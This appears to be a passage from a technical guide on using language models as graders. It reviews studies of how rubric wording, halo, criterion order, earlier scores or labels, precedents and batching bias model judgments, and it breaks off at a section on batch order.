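Evaluators reword rubrics far more often than they reverse them. In the study of 141 safety questions described earlier, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in scores. Small shifts can still change the order of items that rank close together, such as the graders themselves.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether rewording a rubric changes which models grade more strictly. Eleven models marked student essays in Portuguese and English, using both the original rubric and an independently written paraphrase. Sunkavalli then ranked the models by severity under each version. The rank correlation (Kendall's *τ*) was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English, so the paraphrase reversed the order of about 3 of the 55 pairs of models in Portuguese and 12 in English. A finding that one model is stricter than another may therefore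 hold only for the rubric wording used.

Changing the structure of the rubric also had a large effect. When the models gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model.

Wording also affects which grader looks most accurate. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, using three prompts that differed in wording and output format. The same model agreed best with human judgments under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Evaluators should test candidate graders with the rubric the pipeline will use, and preferably also with a paraphrase of it.

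### Measuring halo

With many rubrics, the grader gives several marks at once, such as for accuracy, clarity and completeness. *Halo* occurs when the grader's overall impression of an answer influences these separate marks, making them more correlated than the qualities they measure. Good answers tend to be good in several ways, so the marks should correlate somewhat, but it is difficult to work out how much.

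Sunkavalli does this with the many-facet Rasch model, the regression that separates quality from severity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the quality of each essay from all the graders' marks, along with the severity of each grader and the difficulty of each criterion.
2. Use these to predict the mark that each grader should give each essay on each criterion.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual mark and divide by the expected spread. The result is a standardised residual.
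4. For each grader, correlate the residuals for every pair of criteria across the essays, and average the correlations. Five criteria make ten pairs.

Suppose the model predicts that a grader will give an essay 120 out of 200 for grammar and 140 for argument, but the grader gives 160 and 180, both 40 more than predicted. If a grader's marks for an essay are usually above the predictions on every criterion or below them on every criterion, the average correlation between the differences will be well above zero.

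This method counts any disagreement about the essay as a whole as halo. A grader that noticed a real strength the others missed would also give several marks above the prediction.

Sunkavalli applied it to twelve models, each of which gave 977 Portuguese essays five marks in a single call. The residual correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models.

### A comparison with people that reversed

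Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses, including the hypothesis that models show more halo than trained people. No suitable human marks existed for the Portuguese essays, so Sunkavalli planned to compare the models with people who had marked two sets of English essays. Those people's average halo was 0.15, and the models exceeded it by just over the required margin of 0.10.

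The comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics, so Sunkavalli later had eleven of the models mark the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and analysed everyone together. The direction reversed:

| English essay set | Median of the models | The two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The same human marks had produced figures between 0.00 and 0.26 in the original analysis, so the joint analysis itself may explain the increase. The method estimates essay quality from everyone's marks, and the joint analysis included eleven models and only two people. If people and models disagree about which essays are good, the estimate will mostly reflect the models' marks, and the people's disagreement will look like halo.

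Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the extra check might never have happened if the original result had been negative. Residual correlations are therefore suitable for comparing two ways of running the same grader within one analysis, but not for comparing results from different studies.

### What separate calls do to halo

The obvious remedy for halo is to ask for each mark in a separate call, so that the grader's other marks are never in its context. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive models on 125 of the Portuguese essays. The residual correlation fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was not part of the registered plan.

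A lower correlation isn't necessarily an improvement, because random errors that differ between the marks would also lower it. But if separate calls added only such noise, the variance of the residuals would have to nearly double to lower the correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. An auditor can check for this by running the separate calls twice and seeing whether the marks have become less repeatable. The test didn't measure whether each mark moves closer to an expert's mark for that criterion, which is more important.

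Halo matters even when the evaluation reports only the average of the marks. If *k* criteria have errors of equal size with correlation *h*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*h*]

independent marks. With five criteria, a correlation of 0.31 gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent marks, and 0.16 gives 3.0. This treats the whole residual correlation as error, so the true loss may be smaller.

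Separate calls don't guarantee separate judgments either. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time. In many pairs, people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other answer on the rest. The model graders also saw one criterion per call, but on open-ended tasks even the best of 25 models preferred different answers on different criteria in only 66.5% of those pairs.

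Tossing a coin for each criterion would do better on this measure, because three tosses all match only a quarter of the time and so would produce a conflict in 75% of pairs. The models were much better than coin tosses at getting both sides of a conflict right, with a best result of 45% against 25% by chance. Their verdicts were informative but too similar across criteria. A model can form the same overall impression independently in each call.

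### The order of the criteria

When a grader gives several marks in one call, the order of the criteria also affects the marks. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria as they had the score levels, using 12 orders for the six criteria in HANNA and 8 for the four in SummEval. In 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion, the average mark depended on the criterion's position in the list.

The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the grader and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5 9B on SummEval. On the stories, the same model scored engagement 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first, and 0.25 below when it came fourth. The order of the score levels hardly affected GPT-OSS-120B's scores, but its gaps between criterion positions reached 0.54, so a grader that passes a test of score-level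 order can still fail a test of criterion order.

These rotations can't show whether a criterion's position or the criterion just before it causes the shift, because each criterion usually keeps the same neighbours. The prompt also asked for marks without explanations, and a grader that wrote about each criterion before marking it might behave differently.

A fixed order of criteria may do little harm to a comparison, since it is the same for every system. But editing the rubric can shift marks on criteria whose wording hasn't changed, for example when a new criterion at the top moves all the others down. Averaging over several orders reduces this risk, and it clearly improved agreement with human scores in 6 of 12 comparisons. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem.

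### Evidence that separate calls can cost accuracy

The strongest evidence against separate calls comes from PRIMEAPE. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers. Mikhailov and colleagues had graders decide which of two answers was better, or call a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They scored the verdicts against human ones with macro-F1, which measures how well a grader identifies each of the three possible verdicts and weights them equally.

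When the graders gave no written reasons, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points on average. When they had to give a reason before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve graders did worse.

The reasons themselves may be part of the cause. They averaged 65 words or word-like units in separate calls, instead of 33. People called a tie on truthfulness in 72% of comparisons and on safety in 95%, and the graders already called too few ties. Discussing one criterion at greater length may lead the grader to pick a winner over a trivial difference. In separate calls, asking for reasons lowered macro-F1 most on truthfulness, by 4.6 points.

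However, three features of the study favour joint calls. First, Mikhailov and colleagues chose their prompts based on performance in joint calls, using the same data as the comparison. Second, three weak models gained 7.0 points when they gave reasons in joint calls, largely because more of their verdicts became readable. The other nine models lost about half a point on average, so formatting accounts for some of the 3.0-point gap. Third, the human annotators judged all five criteria for a pair together, so their labels may also contain halo. A joint grader with the same bias would agree with those labels more often.

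Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found no general advantage for either method. They tested three recent low-cost models on nine sets of human-marked texts, with 5,003 judgments per model. The graders explained their verdicts in both conditions. Of 27 comparisons, 16 showed accuracy within 5 points either way, 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed a clear difference:

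| Grader | Texts | Accuracy with the whole rubric in one call, compared with separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Essays by English learners | 5.9 points higher |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Essays by English learners | 6.1 points higher |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Long answers to general questions | 5.3 points lower |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Replies from AI assistants | 4.5 points lower |

The gains on learner essays came with a change in severity. Luna marked these essays an average of 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 levels too low with the whole rubric. This small reduction in severity doesn't show that Luna distinguishes the criteria better. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. The two sets of runs were also eight days apart, so a change to a hosted model could have contributed to the differences.

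Scoring each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as scoring them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because the graders wrote an explanation for every criterion either way and, for two of the three models, the provider charged less for the repeated instructions. By comparison, running a joint prompt in three different orders costs about three times as much as running it once.

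### Choosing between joint and separate calls

This choice should depend mainly on how the marks will be used. An evaluation that reports accuracy and safety separately needs marks that can vary independently, so separate calls are the better default. They remove the effect of criterion order and seem to reduce halo, at a moderate extra cost. Evidence from PRIMEAPE suggests keeping the written reasons short, or at least checking whether they help. If only the total matters and the budget is tight, a reasonable alternative is a joint call repeated with the criteria in two or three random orders.

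Some rubrics also have criteria that depend on one another. A criterion such as "explains each setting it recommends" is hard to apply without information about which settings count as recommendations, and a separate call has to repeat that information. A joint call also shows the grader that clarity has its own mark, which may make it less likely to take points off accuracy for clumsy writing. But the clarity mark may influence the next one.

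An auditor can measure this directly, without estimating residuals, by changing one quality of an answer and leaving the others alone. For the cookie question, one version might read "Set HttpOnly, Secure and SameSite=Strict." A second version would give exactly the same advice in rambling, awkward sentences. After an expert confirms that the facts match, the grader marks both versions for accuracy and clarity. The measure of halo is then

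spillover = fall in the accuracy mark / fall in the clarity mark.

If the clarity score falls by 2 points and the accuracy score by 0.5, the spillover is 0.25. It should be close to zero, because the accuracy itself has not changed. A third version, well written but without HttpOnly, tests for spillover from accuracy to clarity.

The auditor can grade about a hundred such sets of answers with both joint and separate calls to see which method better prevents the score on one criterion from affecting the others, for that grader and rubric. The auditor should also compare both methods with expert marks. The experts should mark one criterion at a time so that their own halo effect doesn't bias the comparison.

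## Earlier scores and verdicts

When a judge model gives several scores in a single call, its score for clarity can influence its score for accuracy. Scores from earlier calls can have a similar effect if the pipeline puts them in the prompt.

In a revision loop, a system rewrites a failed answer until it passes, and the grading prompt may include the number of attempts and the last score. In a staged classifier, a cheap model labels each item and a stronger one checks the label. A third grader may read two conflicting verdicts before choosing between them. If a grader handles many items in one long conversation, its verdicts on earlier items remain in its context. Some systems also retrieve similar past cases and include the decision on each in the prompt.

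### People who see the first answer

People often check work with the first result in front of them, and agreeing with it takes less effort than judging from scratch. In dependent verification, a second coder sees the code that the first coder gave a record, such as a code for occupation or cause of death, and changes it if it looks wrong. In non-blind second marking, the second examiner can see the first examiner's mark. Similarly, a peer reviewer may read the other reviewers' scores before giving one.

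Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, face this problem too. In dependent interviewing, the interviewer reads out the respondent's previous answer and asks whether it still applies. This removes many false changes, such as when someone describes the same job differently two years running. But Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, warn that it may create false stability instead. A respondent who confirms a wrong answer carries the error into later interviews.

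A processing mistake in a German panel survey on work and welfare made it possible to study this. In one round, some respondents heard incorrect information about their own past benefits, and official records showed what they had received. A large proportion confirmed the incorrect information. People with more complicated benefit histories were more likely to do so, and personality also seemed to play a part. Neither signs of careless answering elsewhere in the interview nor the interviewer's characteristics predicted it.

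Question difficulty therefore seems to have mattered more than general carelessness, which fits the prediction that context matters most for borderline answers. A grader that is reliable on easy answers could still be swayed by context on borderline ones.

### Eight graders and a low earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested what happens in a revision loop. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer for each of 20 tasks, which were divided equally between summaries, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers kept answers of moderate to good quality. Eight graders scored them from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions:

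1. The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
2. The prompt also said that the answer was a revision.
3. The prompt also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4.

The answer was the same in all three conditions, so the prior score was not evidence of its quality, but the graders weren't told this. Each grader marked each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, which accounts for the 192,000 calls. The table compares the third condition with the first.

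| Grader | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
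| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores clearly fell for most graders. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable effect, and the effect on Llama 3.3 70B was too small to matter in most evaluations. Model size does not reliably predict the size of the shift, since the smallest Llama model shifted most and the middle one least.

The change in average score doesn't reliably predict the change in pass rate. DeepSeek-R1's average fell nearly four times as far as Gemma 2 9B's, but Gemma's pass rate fell further. The change in pass rate, like the flip rate, depends heavily on how many answers are close to the pass mark.

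The average fall also depended on the type of task. It was 0.34 for factual questions, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but only 0.05 for code review. Temperature had no clear effect.

Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a drop without any anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this in the 60 combinations of grader and task that averaged between 3 and 4.5 in the first condition. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the limit at the top of the scale can't fully explain the drop.

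A bias like this can widen the gap between two systems even if every revised answer gets the same kind of prompt. Suppose system X passes 70% of the time on the first attempt and system Y 50%, and a blind grader would pass 60% of either system's revisions. After two rounds, X has passed 88% and Y 80%. If showing the grader the old score lowers the pass rate for revisions by 22 points, to 38%, the totals become 81% and 69%. The gap grows from 8 points to about 12 because more of Y's answers go to a second round.

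### Presence and value

If graders anchor on the value of a prior score, a 1.0 should lower the mark more than a 3.9. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade one piece of creative writing with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

The average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision, and 4.36 when it included a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues also recorded the probabilities the model gave to the first digit of the score. Without a prior score, the model gave a 93% probability to a 5 and 7% to a 4. With one, it gave almost 100% to a 4, whichever prior score the prompt contained. The researchers call this pattern threshold-like because showing any low score had a large effect, while changing its value had very little.

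The pattern may not be general. It appeared weakly in Llama 3.2 3B, while the two larger Llama models barely responded to prior scores. The first digit is also a coarse measure, since 4.1 and 4.9 both begin with 4.

GPT-4.1 did show ordinary anchoring on another task. When it graded a summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, so a prior score of 3.9 led to a score about 0.8 higher than a prior score of 1.0 did. The same grader can therefore respond mainly to the presence of a prior score on one task and to its value on another.

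Replacing the exact earlier score with a vaguer note, such as "previously failed", won't reduce anchoring if the presence of an earlier verdict is enough to lower the new mark.

### Wrong labels in a compliance check

The second experiment used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model, Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then labelled them again.

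On the 222 messages the older model had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3% when it was. Calling the task a revision without showing the label made little difference (23.0% correct).

However, most of the repeated mistakes were not due to anchoring. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the older model for 65.8% of these messages when the prompt did not include that label, and for 81.5% when it did.

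Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, for each of the 219 messages that the older model had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had labelled 167 of the messages correctly without a label in the prompt, and it switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 of those (10.2%). A few of these switches might have happened on a repeated call even without the wrong label, but the 95% interval for the fall in accuracy (3.2 to 12.3 points) excludes zero.

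Showing the wrong label increased agreement with it by 15.8 points in the first group and 7.3 in the second. The labels in the first group were mistakes a model had really made, so they were probably more plausible than random ones, and the messages were probably harder. This fits the German survey, in which people with complicated histories were more likely to confirm an error. Testing a pipeline with random wrong labels may therefore underestimate the effect of its real errors.

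### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

To reduce the influence of earlier verdicts, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning that told the grader to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision information. They also tested an instruction to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score.

The first test used GPT-4.1 and the summary described above. The last two columns are estimates from a straight line fitted to the results for the four prior scores.

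| Prompt | No prior score | Average with a prior score | Total shift | Estimate with a prior score of 1.0 | Estimate with a prior score of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 3.08 | 4.55 |

With the warning, the grader gave almost the same mark whatever the prior score was, but that mark was still nearly half a point below the one it gave without a prior score. The slope compares only prompts that contain a prior score, so it can fall to zero even when all of them produce lower marks than the prompt without one. The grader may have disregarded the number but still treated the answer as one that had already failed, though the experiment didn't test this.

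The warning also raised marks when the prompt contained no old score. An evaluator who tested the warning only on prompts with old scores would see the average rise from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark, and might conclude that it had removed much of the bias. A fair test needs prompts with and without the warning, each with and without an old score.

Step-by-step reasoning made this grader more sensitive to the earlier score. The total shift grew by almost half, and the slope nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.51. Reasoning may give the grader more chances to find faults that justify a low earlier score, though again the experiment can't show why. Reasoning also increased the number of tokens by 18%, compared with 6% for the warning. All these results come from one summary, so other texts could give different results.

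On the compliance task, the warning was more useful:

| Prompt | Old errors corrected, label hidden | Old errors corrected, wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other messages, label hidden | Accuracy on the other messages, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |

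With the warning, showing a wrong label had no net effect on accuracy for the messages the older model had got right. The interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a moderate effect is possible. For the other messages, the warning roughly halved the old label's influence.

The two tasks may differ because the old verdict was a label in one and a score in the other. A wrong label biases the grader toward one particular category, so a grader that ignores which label it sees has little bias left. A low score can also make the grader stricter in general, and the warning didn't prevent that.

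Step-by-step reasoning corrected the most old errors when the label was hidden, but lost 14.4 points of that advantage when the label was shown. Its effect on the other messages was too uncertain to distinguish from that of the standard prompt. Neither instruction is therefore a safe substitute for removing the old verdict. Evaluators who must keep it in the prompt should test the warning on data from their pipeline.

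### High scores and newer models

All the earlier scores in the main experiment were below the pass mark, because answers that pass leave the revision loop, so the results can't show whether a high earlier score inflates marks. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models responded more to high anchors than to low ones when estimating quantities. If the same is true of grading, a pipeline that shows the grader earlier passes could produce more biased marks than one that shows earlier fails.

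Less confident models were also more susceptible to anchors, whether or not they were accurate. A confidently wrong model resisted anchors as well as a confidently right one, so a grader's resistance to an old score is not evidence that its own judgment is good.

The graders that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested are now old, and newer models appear to resist irrelevant numbers much better, at least on factual questions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to estimate 50 factual quantities after showing them a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random generator. The effect is measured by

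index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The average index was low for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 0.95 for Qwen3 8B, a small, older model. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

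This is weak evidence about grading, because GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the quantities. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how much prior knowledge matters. On general knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, its index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so it more or less repeated the anchor. People with partial knowledge usually fall between these extremes. A grader judging the quality of an answer is neither recalling a memorised fact nor estimating an invented quantity, so neither result shows how the model would grade.

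Models that reason before answering may also be less vulnerable. According to Jhang, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still gave marks 0.27 lower when shown a low prior score. A prior score is a more plausible guide than a random number. *AnchorBench*, a benchmark that Yiderigun Borjigin and co-workers released in August 2026, separates plausible from irrelevant anchors for this reason, and an auditor should do the same.

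### Past decisions on similar cases

The best evidence on recent models comes from a task closer to grading. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models approve or deny requests such as refunds under a written policy. Each prompt also contained three past cases, which were copies of the request with a few details changed.

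In one example, a customer requested a refund for a game after playing it for three hours, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash denied the request in all six runs when the past cases were marked as denied, and approved it in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

The table shows how much approval rose when the researchers changed all three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve".

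| Model | Fictional policies, rise in points | Paraphrases of real policies, rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 30.9 | Not tested |

These effects are for difficult cases, because Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek approved on some attempts and denied on others. Luna was more consistent on many of them. Without past cases, it made the same decision in all six runs on each of 45 requests under the real policies, but the recorded decisions still shifted its approval rate on those requests by 27 points.

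The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the prompt omitted the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the requests looked weaker next to stronger ones. Survey researchers would call this contrast, and would call the effect of the old verdicts assimilation. An auditor who removed a past case along with its verdict would measure only the sum of the two effects, which might be close to zero even if both were large.

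The recorded decisions also had more effect when the past cases closely resembled the request. In a separate run, they shifted approval by 43 points when the cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

A grader's own verdicts on earlier items can also influence it, though less directly. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) placed 5 to 50 earlier judgments before a new item about code, an online comment or a meal. The earlier judgments were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Across 12 models, a model's usual verdict changed from what it was in a fresh conversation in 15% of cases overall and 29% of cases involving code. Five earlier judgments had about the same effect as fifty, and verdicts shifted most on items the model was already unsure about.

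The direction is less clear. Temkit reports an average shift of about 5 points towards "no". But the reported score is negative, which the paper defines as fewer "no" verdicts after a mostly "no" history. In a further test on code with two small models, the probability of "yes" also rose after both kinds of history. The results could mean that the models follow the tone of the earlier verdicts or that they move against it. The evenly split history also had a sizeable effect, so some of the change comes from having any history at all.

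### Who gave the earlier verdict

An old verdict's influence also depends on its stated source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that everyone in a group of friends, experts or other language models had given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever the source.

When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer to a reading comprehension question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were experts and 16.0% if the sources were other language models. Without seeing any sources' answers, the models got 10–12% of these questions wrong, so most of the 16.0% was ordinary error. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% for experts and 38.7% for language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

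A single expert also had more influence than a single language model. When the two disagreed and the model being tested changed its original answer to a reading question, it moved towards the expert 91% of the time.

The same earlier score may affect a model grader more when it is labeled "expert review" than when it is labeled "automated check". If human reviewers have scored only one system's answers, both the score and its label confound the comparison between systems. An auditor can test the label's effect by keeping the score and changing only its stated source.

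### When an earlier verdict is useful evidence

Following an earlier verdict can be reasonable. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* points out that an anchor may be the only information available about an invented quantity, so relying on it is arguably rational. A competent grader's earlier verdict on the same answer is better evidence than such an anchor.

Suppose an earlier grader is right 80% of the time, for good and bad answers alike. A fail is then four times as likely for a bad answer as for a good one, so it cuts the odds that the answer is good to a quarter of what they were. A later grader that had put the chance of a good answer at 50% should lower it to 20%, while one that had put it at 95% should lower it only to 83%. The greater influence of old verdicts on borderline answers could therefore come from sound reasoning as well as from anchoring.

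GPT-4.1 treated old scores of 3.9 and 1.0 alike when it graded the piece of creative writing, which is harder to defend because a 3.9 is much weaker evidence of a bad answer. In a revision loop, the old score also belongs to an earlier draft and may reflect a fault that the system has since fixed.

Even a competent grader's verdict adds less information than it seems to if the other grader makes the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the limit for its panels at roughly two to three independent votes.

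In the example above, two independent passes would multiply the odds that the answer is good by 16. With an error correlation of 0.21, the probability that both graders are right is 0.8² + 0.21 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.674, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.2² + 0.21 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.074. Two passes then multiply the odds by only about 9, with the first contributing a factor of 4 and the second a factor of 2.3.

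In the compliance data, the harm from wrong labels isn't enough to decide whether a grader should see old labels. With the old labels hidden, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than the older model's 219. Of the 100 messages that only one of the two models got right, the older model got 52. Its labels were therefore about as good as GPT-4.1's own judgment. But the experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measured the harm of seeing old labels and not the benefit.

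An auditor can measure both by showing the grader the real earlier verdicts, right and wrong. Let *e* be the earlier grader's error rate, *l* the accuracy lost on items it got wrong, and *g* the accuracy gained on items it got right. The net gain from showing the verdicts is

(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*.

For the compliance messages, *e* is 0.50 and *l* is 10.4 points. Showing the old labels would improve overall accuracy if it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the other messages by more than 10.5 points, from 76.3% to about 87%. If the earlier model had been wrong only 10% of the time and *l* were the same, a gain of 1.2 points would be enough.

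This calculation applies when the pipeline will use only the final verdict, but not when the second grader's job is to find the first one's errors or when someone will later count both verdicts. Suppose the second grader's own reading favours a pass by 4 to 1, and an equally reliable earlier grader gave a fail. The combined evidence is evenly balanced. If the second grader defers to the earlier fail, the record contains two fails, and anyone who treats them as independent will put the odds at 16 to 1 against the answer.

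When one grader checks another's verdict, it should grade the work without seeing that verdict first. Software can then combine the two verdicts and keep any disagreement for a person to examine.

In a revision loop, the grader may need some information from the previous round to check that the system fixed a fault. The prompt can then name the fault, such as a missing HttpOnly setting, instead of giving the previous score. Naming the fault could still make the grader stricter about everything else, so the auditor should have it grade corrected answers with and without the fault named in the prompt, and compare the scores.

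## Other answers in the same prompt

A grading prompt with no earlier verdict on an answer may still contain other answers. Some evaluators put many unrelated answers in one prompt to save money, and these should not affect one another's marks. Others ask the grader to choose between two answers to the same question, and the verdict may depend on which comes first.

### What batching assumes

Grading a batch of items in one prompt can save a lot of money. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, give the example of labelling 100,000 texts on four variables. Labelling one text on one variable per prompt takes 400,000 requests. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 requests and cuts token costs by more than 80%.

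Batching assumes that the verdict on each item depends only on that item, but nothing in an ordinary language model guarantees this. The model writes its verdicts in order, so when it reaches the twelfth item in a batch of 25, its context holds the other 24 items and the eleven verdicts it has already written.

Most tests of batching have measured accuracy, with reassuring results. Pipal and colleagues had eight models label 3,962 tweets that experts had already labelled, in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 points of accuracy with one. They call batches of 25 to 100 safe for most current models.

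Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*. They had models sort 790 abstracts for a medical review. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 99% of the relevant abstracts at every batch size below 790, and 98% with all 790 in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% when given one abstract at a time and 98% in batches of 200. GPT-5 mini was the main exception, falling from 88% in batches of 200 to 48% in batches of 400.

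Both studies shuffled their items once and kept that order, so at any given batch size each item always had the same neighbours. Neither study could therefore show whether a different shuffle would have changed the verdicts.

### The same items in new batches

Xie and Alanwar tested this in *Judged in Company*, using three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, the grader rated social media comments on a five-level scale, and comments rated at the level for personal insults or higher counted as flagged. In the short-answer task, it marked students' science answers as incorrect, partial or correct against a reference answer. In the third task, it rated reviews from one to five stars to decide whether each deserved at least four.

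Five small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and then in batches of 25. For the batched grading, the items were randomly divided into 80 batches three independent times. The table compares the share of decisions that changed between two of these divisions with the noise baseline, which is the largest effect of a trivial edit.

| Grader | Harm: new batches | Harm: trivial edit | Short answers: new batches | Short answers: trivial edit |
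|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% |

One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," which matches the reference answer apart from the odd pronouns. Qwen3 4B marked it correct when grading it alone, partial in two random batches, and correct in a third. It gave its verdict a probability of at least 85% every time.

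Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions on the same two tasks, 4.2 to 9.1 points above their baselines. Decisions about star ratings were much steadier. New batches changed only 2.9–3.9% of the small models' decisions about whether a review deserved four stars, although the exact number of stars changed for 16–21% of reviews. Star rating is easy for these models, so few reviews were borderline.

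These shifts hardly affected accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment (or correct answer) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment (or flawed answer), with ties counting as half. Moving from single items to batches changed AUROC on the two harder tasks by between −0.033 and +0.010. For Gemma 4 E4B on harm, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835, while the share of comments that the model flagged fell from 49% to 31%. An evaluator who reported the share of harmful outputs would have got a very different result with batching, and checking AUROC would not have revealed the change.

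Batching only the items that the grader is sure about doesn't help much, and neither does using small batches. Decisions on items that a model was sure about when it graded them alone still changed between batches 6–21% of the time, compared with 14–38% for other items. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those made when items were graded alone, and with fifty, 12–23% did.

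### Order, slot and neighbours

Putting an item in a new random batch changes which other items share its prompt, what order they come in, and which slot the item occupies. Xie and Alanwar separated these factors by changing the batch in four ways.

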